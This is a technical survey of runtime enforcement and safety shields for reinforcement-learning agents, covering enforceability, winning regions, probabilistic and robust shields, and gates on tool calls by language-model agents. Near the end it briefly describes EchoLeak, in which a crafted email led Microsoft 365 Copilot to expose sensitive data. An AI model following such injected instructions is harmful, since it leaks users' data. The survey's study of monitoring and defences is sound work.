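It can be hard to tell whether a monitor could enforce a complex first-order formula. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2022) proved that, for enforcers that cause and suppress actions, a policy in one large class of safety policies is enforceable if and only if it is equivalent to a policy in a simpler class, which is defined by the form of its formulas. A policy writer can therefore work in the simpler class without losing any enforceable policy from the larger one. In 2024, Hublet and colleagues defined a class of policies that can be enforced proactively and gave an algorithm that they proved sound.

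The newest tool in this line of work is EnfGuard, presented in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025). Hublet, Lima and colleagues built it because earlier proactive enforcers were slow and could not express many useful policies. EnfGuard supports functions, aggregations and named subformulas. An aggregation lets a policy limit a total, such as the sum of a customer's payments in a month. The developers tested EnfGuard on six new benchmarks of real and synthetic policies and logs, and report that it enforces realistic policies without adaptation and is fast enough for practical use. However, they created the benchmarks themselves, and a replayed log does not react to commands as a running system would.

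The enforcer can also break one rule by causing an action that another rule requires. Tax law may require the company to keep Ann's invoices for ten years. If she asks for deletion in the first year, the enforcer cannot satisfy both rules, and it cannot suppress her request, which comes from outside. As in the pedestrian crossing example, each rule is enforceable on its own. Legislators or policy writers have to resolve the conflict with an exception for invoices.

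Some policies require actions that no enforcer can bring about. A library's computer cannot make a borrower return a book, but it can charge a fee for each day the book is late. Changing the policy from "return the book within three weeks" to "return it within three weeks or pay a daily fee" therefore makes it enforceable.

Even when an enforcer can cause an event, it relies on other code to carry that event out correctly. Hublet, Basin and colleagues point out in *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement* (2025) that policies usually refer to abstract events such as delete, whereas a system performs many small concrete actions. Developers must ensure that those actions report the right events and that each command has the intended effect. If the command delete(Ann) removes a row from the main database but leaves a copy in a backup, the enforcer's record will show that the company met its deadline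 even though Ann's data still exist.

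## How does a reinforcement-learning shield fit the theory?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent repeatedly observes its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. By trial and error, it learns to choose the actions that earn the most reward. Nothing in this process keeps the agent from trying a dangerous action, and a low reward comes only after the damage is done. A shield is a monitor that blocks or replaces the agent's unsafe actions before they take effect. Its designers compute it in advance from a specification of what is unsafe and a model of the environment.

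Shields began in hardware design. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, wanted to guarantee a few critical rules for circuits that are too complex to verify. Their example is a controller for the traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. It may use car sensors, timers and elaborate optimisation, but three rules matter most:

- The two roads never have green lights at the same time.
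- If an emergency vehicle is approaching, both lights are red.
- Green never passes from one road to the other without a step in which both lights are red.

The shield reads the controller's inputs and outputs at each step and corrects any output that would break a rule. Bloem and colleagues require two things of it. *Correctness* means that the controller and shield together satisfy the rules, even if the controller alone does not. *Minimum interference* means that the shield changes the controller's output only if necessary, and as little as possible. A traffic-light shield that always showed red on both roads would be correct, but it would violate minimum interference because it ignores the controller.

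Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted the idea to learning agents. They put the shield in one of two places:

- A *preemptive* shield acts before the agent chooses. At each step it gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from.
- A *post-posed* shield acts after the agent chooses. It passes on a safe action and replaces an unsafe one. The agent may also submit a ranking of several actions, and the shield then takes the first safe one.

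A preemptive shield resembles a security automaton, since it lists the actions for which it has a transition. A post-posed shield is closer to an edit automaton that suppresses one action and inserts another.

The theory of edit automata treats the program's attempted actions as a fixed sequence, but an agent in training learns from what the shield does. When a post-posed shield replaces an action, the training procedure can either punish the agent for its original choice or credit that choice with the reward the replacement earned. The agent may keep choosing unsafe actions even if it is punished, and credit gives it no reason to stop. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay in place after training in both cases.

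### How the terms correspond

*Follow the STARs* (2025) traces shielding back to the runtime monitoring of programs and to supervisory control, a branch of engineering that restricts what a control system may do. Most terms from the theory of monitors have a direct counterpart:

| Theory of monitors | Shield | In a water tank |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Agent | Learned valve controller |
| Controllable action | Agent's action | Command to open or close the valve |
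| Only-observable action | Environment's move | Change in the water level |
| Property | Safety specification | The tank never overflows |
| Set of possible executions | Environment model | Limits on how fast water flows |
| Soundness | Correctness | No execution breaks the specification |
| Transparency | Minimal interference | The shield leaves safe commands alone |

An execution therefore alternates between environment moves and agent actions, and the shield can change only the actions. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same distinction, treating the agent's observations as uncontrollable variables and its actions as controllable ones. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also divides a specification's variables into those the environment sets and those the system sets.

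Soundness closely matches correctness, although Alshiekh and colleagues also require the shield to leave the agent at least one action at every step. Transparency matches minimal interference less closely, and the water tank example shows where they differ.

### Why a shield can neither wait nor stop

Edit automata can enforce more than safety properties by withholding actions. Bloem and colleagues rule this out for shields, which cannot insert or delete time steps because a circuit has to produce an output at every step.

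Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2016), in *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers*, state the restriction formally. If E(σ) is the monitor's output on input σ, they require

|σ| = |E(σ)|

where the bars denote length. For each event that comes in, exactly one event goes out. They also require that the monitor never take back what it has already output. To withhold the first half of a two-part message, such a monitor would have to send something else in its place.

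Bloem and colleagues also exclude halting. If a shield switches off the agent driving a car, the car keeps moving and may crash, because halting stops the agent's actions but not the environment's moves.

In 2000, Schneider considered a monitor that notifies the program of an unacceptable step instead of halting it, so that the program can substitute another step and continue. He observed that allowing monitors to choose between halting and notifying would not change the set of policies they can enforce, but requiring them to notify would shrink it.

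Schneider's example is a limit on waiting time, counted in execution steps. Suppose the limit is 100 steps and the resource is still in use after the hundredth. Any further step would break the limit, so no substitute action is acceptable and only halting keeps the execution valid. He considered it an open question whether such policies mattered in practice for security. They matter a great deal for physical systems, where a car that has not yet gone over a cliff can already be too close to stop.

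### A safe action at every step

Because a shield cannot halt, a specification can be a safety property and still have no shield. To state the condition exactly, let g be the current situation, meaning everything about the past that the shield has to remember. The environment makes a move l, the agent or shield chooses an action a, and the result is a new situation δ(g, l, a). A shield can guarantee the specification if and only if there is a set W of situations such that

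1. W contains the starting situation,
2. no situation in W breaks the specification, and
3. ∀g ∈ W, ∀l, ∃a: δ(g, l, a) ∈ W.

The last line means that whatever the environment does, some action leads to another situation in W.

If such a set exists, the shield enforces the specification by allowing only actions that stay inside it. Conversely, suppose some shield can guarantee the specification, and let W be the set of all situations from which a guarantee is possible. If W failed the last condition, the environment could make a move after which every action led outside W, so the guarantee would not have existed.

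Alshiekh and colleagues compute the largest such set, called the winning region, by treating the problem as a game between the system and the environment. The procedure used for the pedestrian crossing marks every situation that is already lost, and the shield then allows exactly the actions that lead to an unmarked one.

The condition that an agent must always have a permitted action appears under several names. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* requires the specification to be "realizable", because otherwise the agent could reach a state with no safe action, and checks this before deployment. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that every "non-blocking" shield is realizable, where non-blocking means that an agent that has complied with the shield so far can always continue to comply, whatever an adversary does. Cano, Henzinger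 and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, include the condition in their definition of a winning strategy, which must permit at least one action in every situation it allows to arise.

The traffic lights meet the condition because showing red on both roads never breaks any of the three rules. In any system with such an action, the shield can repeat it forever as a substitute for halting. A parked car has such an action too, but a car at full speed must slow down before using it.

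### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate planning ahead with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save energy. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows in advance, which is why the agent has to learn. The shield needs to know only how the water moves:

- While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. While it is closed, nothing flows in.
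- Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second.

The specification requires the water level to stay between 1 and 99 litres so that the tank never overflows or runs dry. The valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

A monitor that looks only one step ahead intervenes if the next second could take the level out of range. If the valve has been closed for a while, the level is 94, and the agent chooses to open the valve, then in the worst case water flows in at 2 litres per second and none flows out.

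| Seconds after the request | Worst-case level | What the one-step monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | allows the valve to open, because the next level is at most 96 |
| 1 | 96 | keeps the valve open, because the next level is at most 98 |
| 2 | 98 | has no valid command |

At 98 litres, leaving the valve open for the third second could raise the level to 100, and closing it would break the three-second rule. No rule has been broken yet, but the monitor needed to act two seconds earlier to prevent a violation.

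The shield prevents the valve from opening at any level above 93. Opening the valve commits the tank to three seconds of inflow, which may add 6 litres and so raise the level from 93 to 99. Similarly, closing the valve commits the tank to three seconds without inflow, which may lower the level by 3 litres, so the shield keeps the valve from closing until the level reaches at least 4.

The remaining limits follow from the same arithmetic. If the valve has kept its setting for at least three seconds, the safe commands are:

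| Current setting | Levels at which "open" is safe | Levels at which "closed" is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1 to 93 | 2 to 99 |
| Open | 1 to 97 | 4 to 99 |

In both rows, every level from 1 to 99 appears in at least one column, so the agent always has a safe command. For the first three seconds after a change, the valve rule allows only one command, and the limits in the table ensure that it is safe.

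The game that Alshiekh and colleagues build for the tank has 602 states, each combining a water level with the valve's recent history. Most are winning. If levels are counted in whole litres, nine combinations break no rule but are already lost. Two of them are the worst cases in the first table, 96 litres one second after the valve opens and 98 litres two seconds after.

Without the three-second rule, the one-step monitor would be good enough, because it could close the valve at 98 litres with immediate effect. If the valve had to keep each setting for 50 seconds, no shield would exist. The environment could drain the tank to 1 litre, where the shield would have no safe command, because opening the valve could raise the level to 101 litres and keeping it closed could let the tank run dry. At 49 seconds a shield would still exist, but it could open the valve only when the level was 1 litre.

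A shield may also have to remember more than the current reading. Suppose a car drives towards a wall at position 10 and can change its speed by at most one unit per step. If it has just moved from 4 to 7, its speed is 3, and even the hardest braking takes it to 9 and then into the wall at 10. If it has just moved from 6 to 7, it can stop where it is. The current position is 7 in both cases, so the shield needs the previous position to tell them apart.

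Cano and colleagues study specifications of this kind, with limits on speed (order 1), acceleration (order 2) and the rate at which acceleration changes (order 3). They prove that a shield for a limit of order k must, in general, store the last k positions, including the current one.

### How minimal interference differs from transparency

In the earlier tank example, the level is at 94 litres. If the agent opens the valve, letting in one litre per second, while somebody runs a tap that takes out one litre per second, the level stays at 94 and the execution satisfies every rule. A transparent monitor would have to leave this execution unchanged, but the shield blocks it.

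No sound monitor can avoid this. When the agent asks to open the valve, the monitor cannot determine whether somebody will run the tap, and by the time it can detect this, the valve must stay open. The specification fails the condition for exact enforcement because a violation may come from a change in the water level, which the monitor can only observe. The shield therefore enforces the stricter property that the system never leaves the winning region. This keeps the shield sound for the original specification but forbids some executions that would have satisfied it.

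Minimal interference limits how much stricter the property may be. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far, the action would create a nonzero probability of a violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes the guarantee in terms of agents instead of executions. If an agent already satisfies the specification, a classical shield never blocks its actions. An agent that opens the valve at 94 litres does not satisfy it, even if the tank does not overflow on a particular day, because it would overflow on another. This resembles the transparency requirement for program rewriters, which protects programs whose executions are all valid but does not protect every valid execution of a bad program.

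Work on monitors has moved towards the same wording. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) explains transparency as the minimal necessary intervention. Pinisetty and colleagues give a formal version for monitors that act at every step. The monitor must pass on the next event unchanged if its output so far, followed by that event, satisfies the property. Because this rule checks the event against the monitor's own output, it still applies after the monitor has corrected an earlier event. Precise enforcement guarantees unchanged output only for inputs that are valid from beginning to end.

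This rule cannot apply directly to the tank, because the shield can block a valve command but cannot change the water level. Opening the valve at 94 litres does not violate the property in the first second, so the monitor would have to allow it and would then have no valid commands left. The rule works if the property is replaced with a stricter one, which requires the system to stay in the winning region.

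Minimal interference usually determines when a shield intervenes but not which safe action it chooses. The post-posed shield of Alshiekh and colleagues uses an arbitrary fixed safe action if the agent has not supplied an alternative. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) lets the user supply the replacement, such as braking or the safe action to which the agent assigns the highest value. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* picks the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed, which suits quantities such as speed.

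Bloem and colleagues also limit how long the correction lasts. Suppose the farm road has a green light and the controller tries to turn both lights green. The shield can show green on the farm road alone or red on both, but it cannot determine which the controller should have chosen, so it treats both as possible and uses the controller's next outputs to narrow them down. If the controller next turns the highway light green, the shield assumes that the earlier output should have been red on both roads, because otherwise the controller would have made a second mistake.

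A shield is *k*-stabilizing if it deviates from the controller for at most k consecutive steps after a violation. If the controller makes another mistake during this recovery, the shield switches to a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer minimizes its deviations. For the traffic lights, the synthesis tool found a shield with k = 1 in a fraction of a second.

### What the environment model adds

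The limits of 93 and 4 litres come from the model of the water flow. Without a model, the shield would have to account for every sequence of water levels, including a jump from 50 litres to 100 in one second. No valve command could then prevent an overflow, so the winning region would be empty.

A shield's environment model makes the system nonuniform, as Ligatti and colleagues define the term, because it excludes executions in which the water rises too fast. This is an inference from their definition, not a theorem from the work on shields. They described how nonuniformity allows the precise enforcement of some nonsafety properties. The tank's specification, however, is already a safety property, and the model makes it enforceable by limiting the damage that uncontrollable events can do before the shield's next command.

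Only the environment is restricted in this way. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues must work for any agent, even one that proposes the worst command at every step. In the earlier framework of Bloem and colleagues, the designer may assume that the controller already satisfies some of the rules, which can make the shield smaller, but Bloem and colleagues did not use this option in their experiments.

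The model can be much simpler than the real environment, and it can leave out everything that does not affect safety, such as the heater. But it has to include everything the real environment can do that does affect safety. The tank shows what happens if the modelled inflow is wrong in either direction:

- **The model allows too much.** If the model permits 3 litres per second but the real maximum is 2, the shield stops opening the valve above 90 litres. It remains sound, but it blocks harmless commands at 91, 92 and 93 litres.
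- **The model allows too little.** If the model permits 2 litres per second but the real maximum is 3, the shield opens the valve at 93 litres and the level may reach 102. The shield is unsound.

Heck and colleagues describe a shield's decisions as safe "within the assumed model". In the construction that Alshiekh and colleagues use, the shield stops restricting actions once the environment does something that the model excludes. The shield has to work only in environments that fit the model, so their game counts the execution as won from then on, and every action leads to a winning state. In a tank that fills faster than the model permits, the shield would stop restricting the valve at the first reading that contradicted the model, even if the tank had not yet overflowed.

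## What can a shield guarantee, and what can it not?

The strongest claim made for a shield is that the agent behind it never breaks the safety specification. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) states as a proposition that every outcome of any strategy is safe when the shield is in place. This includes the strategy of an untrained agent, so the guarantee holds from the first step of training. The proof relies on the shield never letting the system leave the winning region.

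The proof does not depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so an engineer can retrain or replace the agent and keep the shield. Bloem and colleagues suggest using this to simplify certification. An engineer would certify only the shield, or the procedure that generated it, instead of certifying a complex design against its critical requirements.

Researchers also make other claims for shields, and these need different assumptions:

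| Claim about the shielded agent | Can a shield guarantee it? | What the guarantee needs |
|---|---|---|
| It never breaks the safety specification, in training or afterwards | yes | a correct model, correct labels, working actuators |
| It never gets into a situation where its goal is out of reach | yes | the same, and often a fairness assumption about the environment |
| It eventually reaches its goal | not just by blocking actions that rule the goal out | a deadline, or a shield that pushes the agent towards the goal |
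| It breaks the specification with at most a given probability | yes, but the shield must disturb some safe agents or know their plans | correct probabilities |
| The same, with probabilities estimated from samples | yes, with a stated level of confidence | samples from the real system or a faithful simulator |

### What the strong guarantee depends on

An incorrect model makes a shield unsound, as in the water tank example, where the real inflow exceeded the modelled one. Incorrect labels have the same effect. A shield looks up the current situation in its model, so it needs a way to translate the agent's observations into that situation. In TempestPy, Pranger and Könighofer's tool, users write this translation as a Python function.

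If the tank's sensor reads one litre low, the shield lets the agent open the valve at 94 litres instead of 93, and the level may reach 100, one litre above the limit. Pranger and Könighofer avoid this risk in their grid worlds by generating the model from the program that defines the environment, but a real tank has no such program.

The shield also needs full control of the actuators. If the valve sticks open, a command to close it does nothing. A designer can allow for some faults by modelling them. If the valve may take an extra second to close, opening it commits the tank to four seconds of inflow, so the shield must not open it above 91 litres. If the valve may stick open forever, the shield cannot safely open it at any level.

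### Why blocking actions cannot make the agent do its job

Suppose the specification for a warehouse robot is that it never hits a shelf. A robot that stands still forever satisfies it, so the shield never intervenes. Only the reward can encourage the robot to deliver parcels, and it doesn't guarantee that the robot will.

Adding the rule that the robot must eventually deliver its parcel does not solve the problem. Suppose a shield does not alter any execution that satisfies the rule, and the robot chooses to wait. The robot could still deliver the parcel later, so the shield must let it wait. The same is true at every later step, so the shield never intervenes, even if the robot waits forever. An edit automaton enforces renewal properties by withholding actions, but a shield cannot withhold actions, and it cannot recover the time the robot has spent waiting.

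A deadline turns the delivery rule into a safety property. If the robot must deliver within 100 steps and the delivery takes 30, the shield can let it wait for 70 steps and then take over. But this overrides a robot that would have delivered at step 120. The shield's model must also cover the whole delivery task, whereas the model for a collision shield needs to include only where the shelves are and how the robot moves.

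### What a fairness assumption adds

Some goals depend on the environment as well as the agent. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, write such goals in GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1. A GR(1) specification has the form

(Iₑ ∧ □Tₑ ∧ □◇Jₑ) ⇒ (Iₛ ∧ □Tₛ ∧ □◇Jₛ)

The left side lists assumptions about the environment, and the right side lists the system's guarantees. I is a condition on the start, T is a rule for every step, and J is a condition that must hold infinitely often (□◇). Each side may have several J conditions. Computing a controller from a GR(1) specification takes polynomial time, whereas doing so from full linear temporal logic can take doubly exponential time.

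One of their test cases is a pump in a mine, with these rules:

- If the water is high and there is no methane, the pump runs at the next step.
- If there is methane, the pump is off at the next step, because it could cause an explosion.

Georgescu and colleagues assume that two consecutive steps of pumping bring the water down. The liveness goal is that high water always eventually clears. Without a further assumption, no controller can guarantee this, because methane might never leave the mine. They therefore add a fairness assumption that two consecutive steps without methane occur infinitely often. The table follows the pump from the start of two such steps.

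| Step | Methane? | Water high? | Pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | on or off |
| 2 | no | yes | on, because of step 1 |
| 3 | yes or no | yes or no | on, because of step 2 |
| 4 | yes or no | no, after two steps of pumping | on or off |

In this case, a shield that enforces the two safety rules also ensures the liveness goal, as long as the fairness assumption holds, because the first rule forces the agent to pump. Most goals have no such rule. In general, Georgescu and colleagues claim only that the goal stays achievable from every state the agent visits, and write that the shield does not enforce it. The shield blocks actions that would make the goal permanently unreachable, but the agent may still never pursue it.

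Nobody can check a fairness assumption while the system runs, because no finite execution violates it. Georgescu and colleagues suggest issuing a warning when the mine has gone many steps without a methane-free window.

### Repairing the specification while the agent runs

The original specification for the mine was stricter. It required pumping whenever the water was high, and it assumed that methane and high water never occur together. If they do, one rule requires the pump to be on and the other requires it to be off, so the shield has no permitted action. Georgescu and colleagues built a system that detects such a failure and repairs the specification:

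1. A checker compares the execution with the assumptions at every step. If one fails, the system pauses the agent.
2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they are consistent with what happened.
3. A synthesis tool tests whether the system can still meet all its guarantees. If so, it computes a new shield.
4. If not, the tool produces a strategy by which the environment could force a violation. The learning program uses it to weaken the guarantees, and repeats this until a shield exists.

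Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification is consistent with the observed execution, that some strategy can satisfy it, and that neither its assumptions nor its guarantees are stronger than before. The new shield is therefore sound for the new specification, which may guarantee less than the old one. In their mine example, either the pumping rule or the methane rule had to be weakened. The logic alone does not determine which, and they chose the pumping rule because they considered an explosion the greater danger.

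The agents used DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and trained for 200,000 steps in a mine where the original assumption held. They were then tested in a mine where it could fail. The table gives averages over ten training runs for the DQN agents. Rewards are negative because they count penalties, and a run succeeds if it obeys the two repaired rules.

| Controller | Reward in the changed mine | Share of successful runs |
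|---|---|---|
| DQN without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| DQN with a fixed shield for the original rules | −747 | 0% |
| DQN with a shield that repairs itself | −765 | 100% |
| Fixed controller computed from the repaired rules, no learning | −1,018 | 100% |

When its rules conflicted, the fixed shield allowed whatever action the agent chose. In those states the agent always pumped despite the methane, probably because pumping earned more reward. The self-repairing shield reduced reward only slightly compared with the fixed shield, and the learning agent using it did much better than the fixed controller.

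The other test was the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine rescues divers before its oxygen runs out. The original model assumed that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step, but in the test it used two per step once the supply fell to 48. The repair allowed for either rate and, in the example Georgescu and colleagues give, dropped the goals of reaching the divers at the two deepest levels. Agents with a fixed shield almost always ran out of oxygen, while those with the self-repairing shield never did. Reward still fell from 225 in training to 59 in the test, partly because the changed game was harder.

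They also trained agents with two methods that teach an agent to respect a constraint instead of blocking its actions. These agents never ran out of oxygen either, but they did very little and scored only about 20, even in the unchanged game.

A repair can only begin after an assumption has failed, which may be too late. The deepest point in *Seaquest* is 92 units down and the submarine rises 4 units per step, so surfacing takes at most 23 steps. At the faster rate of 2 units of oxygen per step, surfacing uses at most 46 units, just under the 48 that remained when the rate changed. If the rate had changed with 40 units left, a submarine at the bottom would have run out of oxygen before surfacing, even though the original shield would have let it go there.

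### Pushing the agent towards its goal

In *Seaquest*, Georgescu and colleagues counted only the oxygen rule when they measured success, because their shield cannot enforce the rescue of divers, which is a liveness property. *Follow the STARs* describes a shield that does enforce liveness, for agents that sample their actions from a probability distribution, as many learned agents do. The shield needs to know which states can follow which, but not the transition probabilities or the rewards. It uses this information to compute which actions make progress towards the goal, and raises their probability.

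A simplified case shows why this can be enough. Suppose a robot circles a factory and passes the turning to its charging station on every lap. If the shield ensures at least a 10% chance that the robot takes the turning each time, the probability that it is still circling after 50 laps is at most about 0.5%, and this approaches zero as the laps continue. The robot could still circle forever, but the probability of that is zero.

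A user can adjust the strength of the push while the robot runs, for instance when its battery is low. The paper includes a proof that, under certain conditions, a weak enough push brings the expected reward as close as desired to that of the unshielded agent. With a weak push, however, the robot may take a long time to reach the station.

### Why a limit on probability needs a probabilistic model

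A robot on a slippery floor may have some chance of falling whatever it does. A classical shield, which permits no risk, is then impossible or blocks almost every action. The natural alternative is to limit the probability of a violation, for example to 20%.

Such a limit is not a property in the sense used for monitors, because one cannot check it on each execution separately. Whether a robot falls in one execution does not show whether its chance of falling is within the limit. Like a hyperproperty, the limit applies to all executions together, but it also depends on how likely each one is. A monitor that sees only one execution needs a model that supplies the probabilities of the others. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and action determine the probability of each next state.

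Shields based on such models commonly use a risk threshold. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. Their shield permits actions whose risk is below the threshold. If there are none, it permits the least risky ones.

Heck and colleagues use a small example to show why testing each action does not limit the total probability of a crash. An agent makes two choices and then faces an unavoidable 10% chance of crashing. At each choice, it can proceed safely or take a shortcut that adds a 10% chance of crashing immediately. The limit on the total probability of a crash is 20%.

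| First choice | Second choice | Total probability of a crash | Highest risk of any one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| shortcut | safe | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| safe | shortcut | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| shortcut | shortcut | 0.271 | 0.19 |

A threshold of 0.2 permits both shortcuts, and taking both breaks the limit. A threshold below 0.19 forbids both, although one alone would be acceptable. The second shortcut is acceptable only if the agent did not take the first, and a threshold shield keeps no record of the agent's past actions. Small risks also accumulate. An agent that takes a 1% risk 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one violation.

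Heck and colleagues prove that shields comparing an action's risk with that of the safest action have the same weakness. Pranger and Könighofer write that their shields provably enforce the chosen threshold. As the example above shows, the threshold can hold for each action's risk but not for the total risk, unless the threshold is zero. In their experiment on a slippery cliff, agents with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 still fell a few times during training, though far less often than the unshielded agent.

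### Why no shield is both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues define two strong guarantees. A shield is *safe* if every agent behind it stays within the limit. It is *permissive* if it never changes the choices of an agent that already stays within the limit. With a limit of zero, a classical shield is both. For any limit between 0 and 1, they construct a five-state MDP in which no shield can be both.

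Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to room 1 or room 2. Each room has a safe door and a door that leads to certain disaster, and the probability of disaster may be at most 0.5. An agent that takes the bad door only in room 1, or only in room 2, has a 50% chance of disaster, which is within the limit. A permissive shield must not interfere with either agent, so it must allow the bad door in both rooms. But then it also allows an agent that takes the bad door in both rooms and is certain to end in disaster.

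When the agent chooses the bad door in room 1, the shield cannot determine what the agent would have done in room 2. The argument against exact monitoring of noninterference had the same form.

### Shields that stay within the limit

Since no shield can have both guarantees, Heck and colleagues weaken one or the other.

The *optimistic* shield adds up the extra risk the agent has taken on the path so far, and assumes that it would have acted as safely as possible everywhere else. After choices d₀ to dₜ in states s₀ to sₜ, the total is

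Σₖ Pr(k) · (Q(sₖ, dₖ) − V(sₖ))

where Pr(k) is the probability of reaching step k along this path, V(s) is the lowest possible probability of disaster from state s, and Q(s, d) is the same probability after choice d. The shield lets the agent choose freely while the total is at most the limit minus V(s₀). In the example with shortcuts, this allowance is 0.1. The first shortcut uses 0.09 of it and the second would add 0.081, so the shield blocks the second.

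The *pessimistic* shield instead assumes the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible everywhere else, and it permits risky choices only after the agent has acted cautiously enough.

In both rooms, the bad door adds 0.5 to the optimistic total, which is exactly the allowance, so the optimistic shield permits it. This shield is permissive but not safe. The pessimistic shield is safe, but it blocks the bad door in both rooms.

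A shield could also allow the bad door only in room 1. This shield would be safe, and it could not interfere with fewer agents without breaking the limit. Heck and colleagues call such shields *saturated* and prove that one always exists. There are usually many, though, and choosing one means choosing which safe agents to interfere with.

Without an algorithm that computes a saturated shield directly, one can be approached step by step. The construction starts by allowing only the safest actions, then goes through a log of choices that agents have made. It permits a choice if even the most dangerous agent allowed by the enlarged shield would stay within the limit. The order matters because permitting one choice can leave no room under the limit for a more useful one.

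An online version needs no log. It blocks an unfamiliar risky choice the first time and may permit it from the next episode on. Updating the shield during an episode would be unsafe, because in the two-room example the shield would allow the bad door in whichever room the agent reached, and disaster would again be certain.

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on three grid worlds and a power-management problem. The table shows results for agents trained only for reward. Each cell gives the probability of reaching a bad state and, in brackets, the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

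| Task | Limit | No shield | Classical | Threshold | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0 (2%) | 0 (2%) | 0.100 (20%) |
| Power management | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0 (77%) | 0.479 (about 100%) | 0.047 (84%) |
| Drone, small map | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0 (21%) | 0.240 (about 100%) | 0.160 (54%) |
| Drone, large map | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0 (16%) | 0.139 (92%) | 0.197 (73%) |

The threshold shield often either did nothing or behaved like the classical shield. On the large drone map, it stayed within the limit and was more permissive than the online shield, but its construction does not guarantee this. The online shield stayed within the limit throughout and was nearly always more permissive than the classical shield. Its figures are approximate because they come from simulations.

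The online shield made 700 to 1,800 decisions per second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the classical one, and used up to about 430 megabytes of memory. The slowdown and memory use are modest for problems of this size, the largest of which had 87,000 states. All these results assume that the probabilities in the MDP are exactly right.

### When the probabilities come from data

Designers usually have to estimate the probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces each estimate with an interval that probably contains the true value. The shield permits only actions that are safe even under the worst probabilities within those intervals.

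The intervals matter most for events that nobody has seen yet. If an action never caused a crash in 100 trials, the simplest estimate of its crash probability is zero, and a shield that uses this estimate treats the action as harmless. The table gives the upper end of the interval instead, calculated with the paper's formula. The last column applies to a model with 1,000 transitions when all the intervals must be correct at once with 95% confidence.

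| Trials without a crash | Upper end, one interval at 95% | Upper end, 1,000 intervals at 95% together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 65% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 1.1% |
| 20,000 | 0.02% | 0.05% |

The shield tracks a violation budget, the probability of a violation that it can still allow. Before each step, the agent chooses an action and assigns a budget to each possible next state. The shield accepts these choices if the expected budget at the next step, under the worst-case probabilities in the intervals, is no more than the current budget.

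This division avoids the two-room problem. The agent starts with a budget of 0.5 and must allocate it before the coin toss. It can give room 1 a budget of 1 and room 2 a budget of 0, which averages 0.5. It may then take the bad door in room 1 but not in room 2. The impossibility result of Heck and colleagues concerns shields that see only the agent's choices along one path. Here the agent must declare in advance how much risk it will take on the other paths, which gives the shield the missing information.

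The main theorem is that if all the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every agent that follows the shield's rules keeps the probability of a violation within the limit. So 95% confidence in the intervals gives 95% confidence in this guarantee. Other theorems bound how much less reward the best shielded agent earns than the best safe agent. This loss shrinks as more samples narrow the intervals.

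The theorem covers errors from having too few samples, but not errors from sampling the wrong system. In the experiments, the samples came from a simulator that could try every action in every state, which is rarely possible with a real machine. Samples also cannot prove that a transition is impossible, so the designer must know either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for every possible transition.

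The experiments used two variants each of three tasks: media streaming, a grid world with bombs, and the game *Pacman*. With few samples, the robust shields were safer than required but earned less reward, and on a slippery version of *Pacman* the smallest samples gave intervals too wide for any shield to exist. As the number of samples grew, the robust shields' reward approached that of a shield with exact probabilities. Shields built on simple estimates often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety requirement at small and moderate sample sizes.

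Each safety measurement used 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs. An agent that breaks the specification in 10% of episodes has about a one-in-five chance of completing 15 without a violation, so a result with no violations is weak evidence that a shield is safe. The case for the robust shields therefore rests mainly on the theorem and its assumptions.

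## What can be enforced on language-model agents that call tools?

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as an email account, a payment system or a file store. The model writes a tool call, for instance a request to transfer $100 to Bob. Ordinary software carries out the call and returns the result, which the model reads before it writes the next call. A gate is a monitor between the model and the tools that checks each call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or replaces it with another.

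Agents need such checks partly because the text they read can steer them. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, now patched. A specially written email could make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything.

Enforcement is easier for a gate than for a shield in one respect, because a gate can usually refuse to send an email and nothing changes. But a gate can rarely hold a call for later, because the model needs the result before it can continue. A gate also cannot recall an email or a payment that has gone out.

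### Two rule languages for agents

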